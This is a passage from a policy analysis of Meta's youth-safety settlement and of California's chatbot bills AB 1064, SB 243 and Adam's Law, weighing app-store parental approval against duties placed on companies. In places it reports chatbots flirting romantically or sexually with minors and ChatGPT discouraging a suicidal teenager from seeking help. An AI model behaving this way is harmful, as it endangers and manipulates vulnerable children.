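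Gonzalez Rogers also had doubts about relying on parents. On 26 August, she asked the parties about ways around the new parental controls and about teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts, the Daily Journal reported. The default limits partly address her second concern, but an inattentive parent can lift them when a child asks. She largely supported the agreement and entered the judgment that day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*.

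An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies and report to a committee of attorneys general. Only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the terms, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported, so a parent can't sue Meta for breaking them. But the settlement does not directly affect the thousands of similar lawsuits families and school districts have already filed, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

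### What the attorneys general still wanted from Congress

State attorneys general are likely to target chatbots next. Whitford and Miller (2026) reported in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* that Phil Weiser of Colorado, a leader of the multistate case, called chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement. Torrez was already drafting a state law to extend child-safety protections to chatbots. A law could cover every company that offers a chatbot in New Mexico, while his court order binds only Meta.

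Attorneys general also continued to press Congress, telling it in November 2026 that more legislation was needed. But 44 of them signed a letter that year opposing a House bill on children's safety. In August, Torrez said that states had protected children "one courtroom at a time for long enough" and asked Congress to extend the protections they had won to every child in the country. He said parents should not have to keep outmatching the technology industry's lobbyists in state after state.

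## California's chatbot bill and the charge that parental control deflects from regulation

A state lobbying fight like the one Torrez described had already taken place in California. When Meta launched ATEP on 23 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign Assembly Bill 1064 (AB 1064), which would have kept unsafe companion chatbots away from children. Critics linked Meta's political spending to the fate of laws like this one.

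### What the critics said

Demand Progress, an advocacy group that had campaigned against a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, responded to Meta's California super PAC on 26 August 2025, four weeks before ATEP existed. In Demand Progress' *Meta Launching Pro-AI PAC After Letting Bots Flirt with Kids* (2025), policy director Emily Peterson-Cassin said that big technology companies had let AI flirt with minors and were now "spending millions to support candidates who will let them keep doing this". She was talking about the whole industry, and one of her examples was that OpenAI's ChatGPT had discouraged a suicidal teenager from seeking help. In *Zuckerberg Funds Pro-AI PACs After Letting Chatbots Flirt with Minors* (2026), she accused Zuckerberg himself of allowing romantic chatbots for minors and then funding super PACs "fighting against state AI laws that could protect kids".

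Sacha Haworth runs the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for technology regulation. On the day ATEP launched, she asked, "How many Super PACs does one industry need?" at a news conference urging Newsom to sign AB 1064, according to Wolffe in *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*.

These statements accuse Meta of hypocrisy and of spending money against laws that could protect children, but none mentions parental control. Other critics charge that parental control moves responsibility from the company to families and app stores. Fairplay, for example, thought the multistate settlement relied too much on tools for parents. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy made a similar point in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), favouring strict default settings because parents "cannot realistically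 keep up with every new parental control".

The hypocrisy charge was fair in September 2025, when ATEP promised to put parents in charge weeks after the leak, while parents still could not switch off Meta's chatbots. The charge is weaker now that Meta has released some controls. It also has little bearing on policy, since parental approval could be a good idea even if Meta promoted it for selfish reasons.

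### What AB 1064 would have required

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the Assembly, wrote AB 1064, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, sponsored it. Companies could not have offered a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the full list:

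- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or safety
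- maximising engagement at the expense of these protections

The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a sustained, humanlike relationship. To qualify, a chatbot had to remember the user's details, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a conversation about personal matters. General assistants that did this also counted, so the bill could have covered Meta AI as well as Meta's AI characters. Until 2027, it would have protected only users the company actually knew were children. After that, companies would have had to treat users as children unless they had reasonably determined otherwise.

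The bill's supporters included state Attorney General Rob Bonta, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and the California Catholic Conference, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support*. The bill passed the Senate 31–6 and the Assembly 60–8.

The main opponents were business and technology associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They argued that no company could meet the "foreseeably capable" standard with a general-purpose chatbot, which can produce an almost unlimited range of replies. For example, weight-loss tips that help most users might encourage a child with an undisclosed eating disorder. The associations predicted that companies would exclude minors, who would then lose tutoring and translation tools. CCIA's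 *Floor Alert* (2025) added that the bill probably violated children's constitutional right to receive information, citing *Brown v. EMA*, the Supreme Court decision that struck down an earlier California law.

The practical objection is serious because the bill would have regulated chatbots based on what they might do, however rarely. Bauer-Kahan answered that a company releasing companion chatbots to children should make them "safe by design". The disagreement is therefore partly about who should bear the consequences if nobody can yet build a chatbot that reliably meets the standard.

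### Meta's silence and Newsom's veto

Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland did not comment on whether the company opposed any of the bills on Newsom's desk, Wolffe reported. Meta lists TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce among the associations it belongs to, but notes that it does not always agree with them. For example, CCIA later sued to block a Texas law on app-store parental approval, the policy Meta favours. Meta therefore belonged to groups fighting AB 1064, but its membership does not show that it asked them to.

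Common Sense Media blamed the bill's defeat on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The public figures available at the time were smaller. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, found that TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, had each reported spending almost $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, and CCIA had reported $60,000. These amounts covered many bills, but they didn't include the summer, when lobbying on AB 1064 was probably most intense. Common Sense Media had reported more than $94,000.

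Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. He called the conduct it targeted "abhorrent" but thought the restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. TechNet thanked him for the veto, and Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that his reasoning echoed the industry's. But he did not argue that parents should decide instead, and his explanation contains no sign that Meta's message about parents influenced the veto.

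Newsom signed a narrower bill, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if they might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours. Newsom wrote that the bill would prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, but on this point it requires only reasonable measures against explicit visual material and against chatbots directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. A romantic conversation in text could fall outside both requirements.

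Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California paediatricians had all withdrawn their support for SB 243 by then. Late amendments had removed independent audits and exempted some products, including video games. CCIA came to prefer SB 243 to AB 1064, while TechNet continued to oppose both bills.

### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

In January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged two competing ballot proposals into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to provide parental controls, check ages, undergo independent safety audits and prevent chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with minors, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Child-safety and civil society groups objected to bypassing the legislature, and the sponsors halted the effort. Lawmakers then built on the measure's framework in two parallel bills, SB 1119 by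 Padilla and AB 2023 by Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks.

The trade associations' response is some of the best evidence for the charge of deflection. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter CCIA also signed, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The associations welcomed the general approach of letting young people use AI with default protections and parental controls. They objected most strongly to outside audits, detailed risk assessments and punitive damages, which would let others examine or punish the companies. But they also thought the rules on parental controls were too prescriptive and supported impact assessments in principle, so they were not simply asking lawmakers to leave everything to parents.

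Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. "Parents can't compete," Newsom said at the signing, referring to the companies' engineering and algorithms.

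The law's main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections designed for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The law also requires independent audits and allows public prosecutors and children who suffer actual harm to sue (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

| | AB 1064 | SB 243, as signed | SB 1119 (Adam's Law) |
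|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in October 2025 | Signed in October 2025 | Signed in September 2026 |
| Sexual content | No chatbot foreseeably capable of erotic or explicit interactions with minors | Reasonable measures against explicit visual material and direct encouragement of sexual conduct | Reasonable measures against obscene or abusive sexual material |
| Romance with minors | No explicit ban | No explicit ban | Reasonable measures against expressing or simulating romantic interest |
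| Role of parents | None | A warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Can change default limits on time, memory and notifications, and block access for under-16s |

The ban on romance was added late. The Assembly committee's summary of SB 1119 for its 1 July hearing doesn't include one, and committee staff suggested that Padilla consider a clearer prohibition on simulated intimacy. Meta is not among the supporters or opponents listed in the same document, and it does not appear to have taken a public position on AB 1064, SB 243, the ballot measure or either of the 2026 bills.

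This silence makes the charge about Meta's money hard to prove in the case of children's chatbots. AB 1064 was a prominent example of the state regulation Meta's super PACs were meant to resist, so Demand Progress could reasonably infer that the money threatened such laws. But the legislature passed AB 1064 before ATEP existed, and no evidence connects the super PACs' spending to the veto. A year later, while Meta's California group still held millions of dollars, the state enacted a law that was stricter about romance. The Senate had passed an earlier version of that law 39 to 0.

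### App-store approval and Meta's case for it

Under app-store parental approval, the store checks users' ages when they open an account and blocks a child's downloads until a parent agrees. The federal App Store Accountability Act would also require a parent's permission for purchases inside apps. Apple and Google, which run the main stores, would do most of the work, so Meta has a commercial reason to prefer this approach to new duties for its own apps.

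Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed laws of this kind by the end of 2025. That December, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law shortly before it was due to take effect. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment, and compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age and get a parent's consent before a child could enter. His order was preliminary, so it did not settle whether such laws are constitutional.

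Meta is far from the only supporter of the federal bill. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the Record* (2025) lists letters backing it from child advocacy organisations, a police union, the conservative group Concerned Women for America and many individuals. Several letters are identical except for the signature, which suggests an organised campaign, though the signers may still have meant what they wrote. Many also cite 88 percent support among parents without giving the poll's question.

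There is a good case for letting parents oversee and approve a teenager's apps "in one place", as Meta wants. Parents now have to learn different controls for each app their children use, and some apps may offer none. State laws can add to the confusion. Adam's Law, for instance, covers chatbots available to users in California, while the court's ban on romantic chatbots in New Mexico protects only children there. A single approval point would cover every app in the store, including those from small developers whom no attorney general is likely to sue.

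California's legislators accepted part of this reasoning. Adam's Law puts duties on chatbot companies, but it directs them to determine a user's age first from the age bracket that app stores or operating systems send to apps under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act.

But uniform rules wouldn't have to rely on parental approval. Congress could instead ban romantic chatbots for minors nationwide, and the GUARD Act would go further by banning all companion chatbots for them. And as long as states pass their own app-store laws, they add to the patchwork too.

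### An illustration: one romantic reply

Suppose a parent has approved Instagram for a 14-year-old who gave their real age. A chatbot in the app then tells the child it is in love with them, the kind of reply the leaked rules allowed. This example shows what each measure could do.

App-store approval would not have prevented the reply. The parent had already approved Instagram, and approval covers the whole app, not what a chatbot inside it may say. A careful parent might have refused the download if the store had warned about romantic chatbots, but then the child would have lost Instagram. A more reliable age check would not have helped either, because the leaked rules permitted such replies to users Meta knew were children.

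When ATEP launched, Meta's parental controls would not have prevented the reply either, since a parent could limit the child's time but could not switch the chatbot off. The switch Meta promised in October 2025 would have worked if the reply came from an AI character and the parent had already turned characters off, but it would not have covered Meta AI. Meta's current default setting should stop Meta AI from giving the reply, and its suspension of AI characters for teenagers removes the other source. Meta imposes both restrictions itself, and they protect the child even if the parent does nothing.

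AB 1064 might have prevented the reply, but indirectly. Its ban covered erotic and sexually explicit interactions, not declarations of love. However, it would have barred Meta from offering the 14-year-old any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of explicit conversation. The Wall Street Journal's tests in April 2025 suggest that some of Meta's chatbots would have failed that standard. A chatbot that Meta had reliably limited to chaste romance could have passed it.

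From July 2027, Adam's Law will require Meta to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child. A single such reply would not necessarily break the law, but written rules that approved such replies almost certainly would. Parents of under-16s in California will also be able to block access to companion chatbots. If Meta AI counts as one, which is likely under the law's broad definition, those parents will have the off switch that Meta's employees wanted in 2024.

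The charge of deflection is therefore right about app-store approval as a response to the chatbot scandal, because approval would let parents decide about downloads but leave Meta free to decide what its chatbots say to children. The charge is less convincing as an explanation of what happened in California, where the successful argument against AB 1064 was that teenagers needed access to AI. Lawmakers can also combine parental controls with duties on companies, as the measure backed by Common Sense Media and OpenAI did. Adam's Law does the same, letting parents raise a child's daily time limit but not waive Meta's duty to prevent romantic replies.
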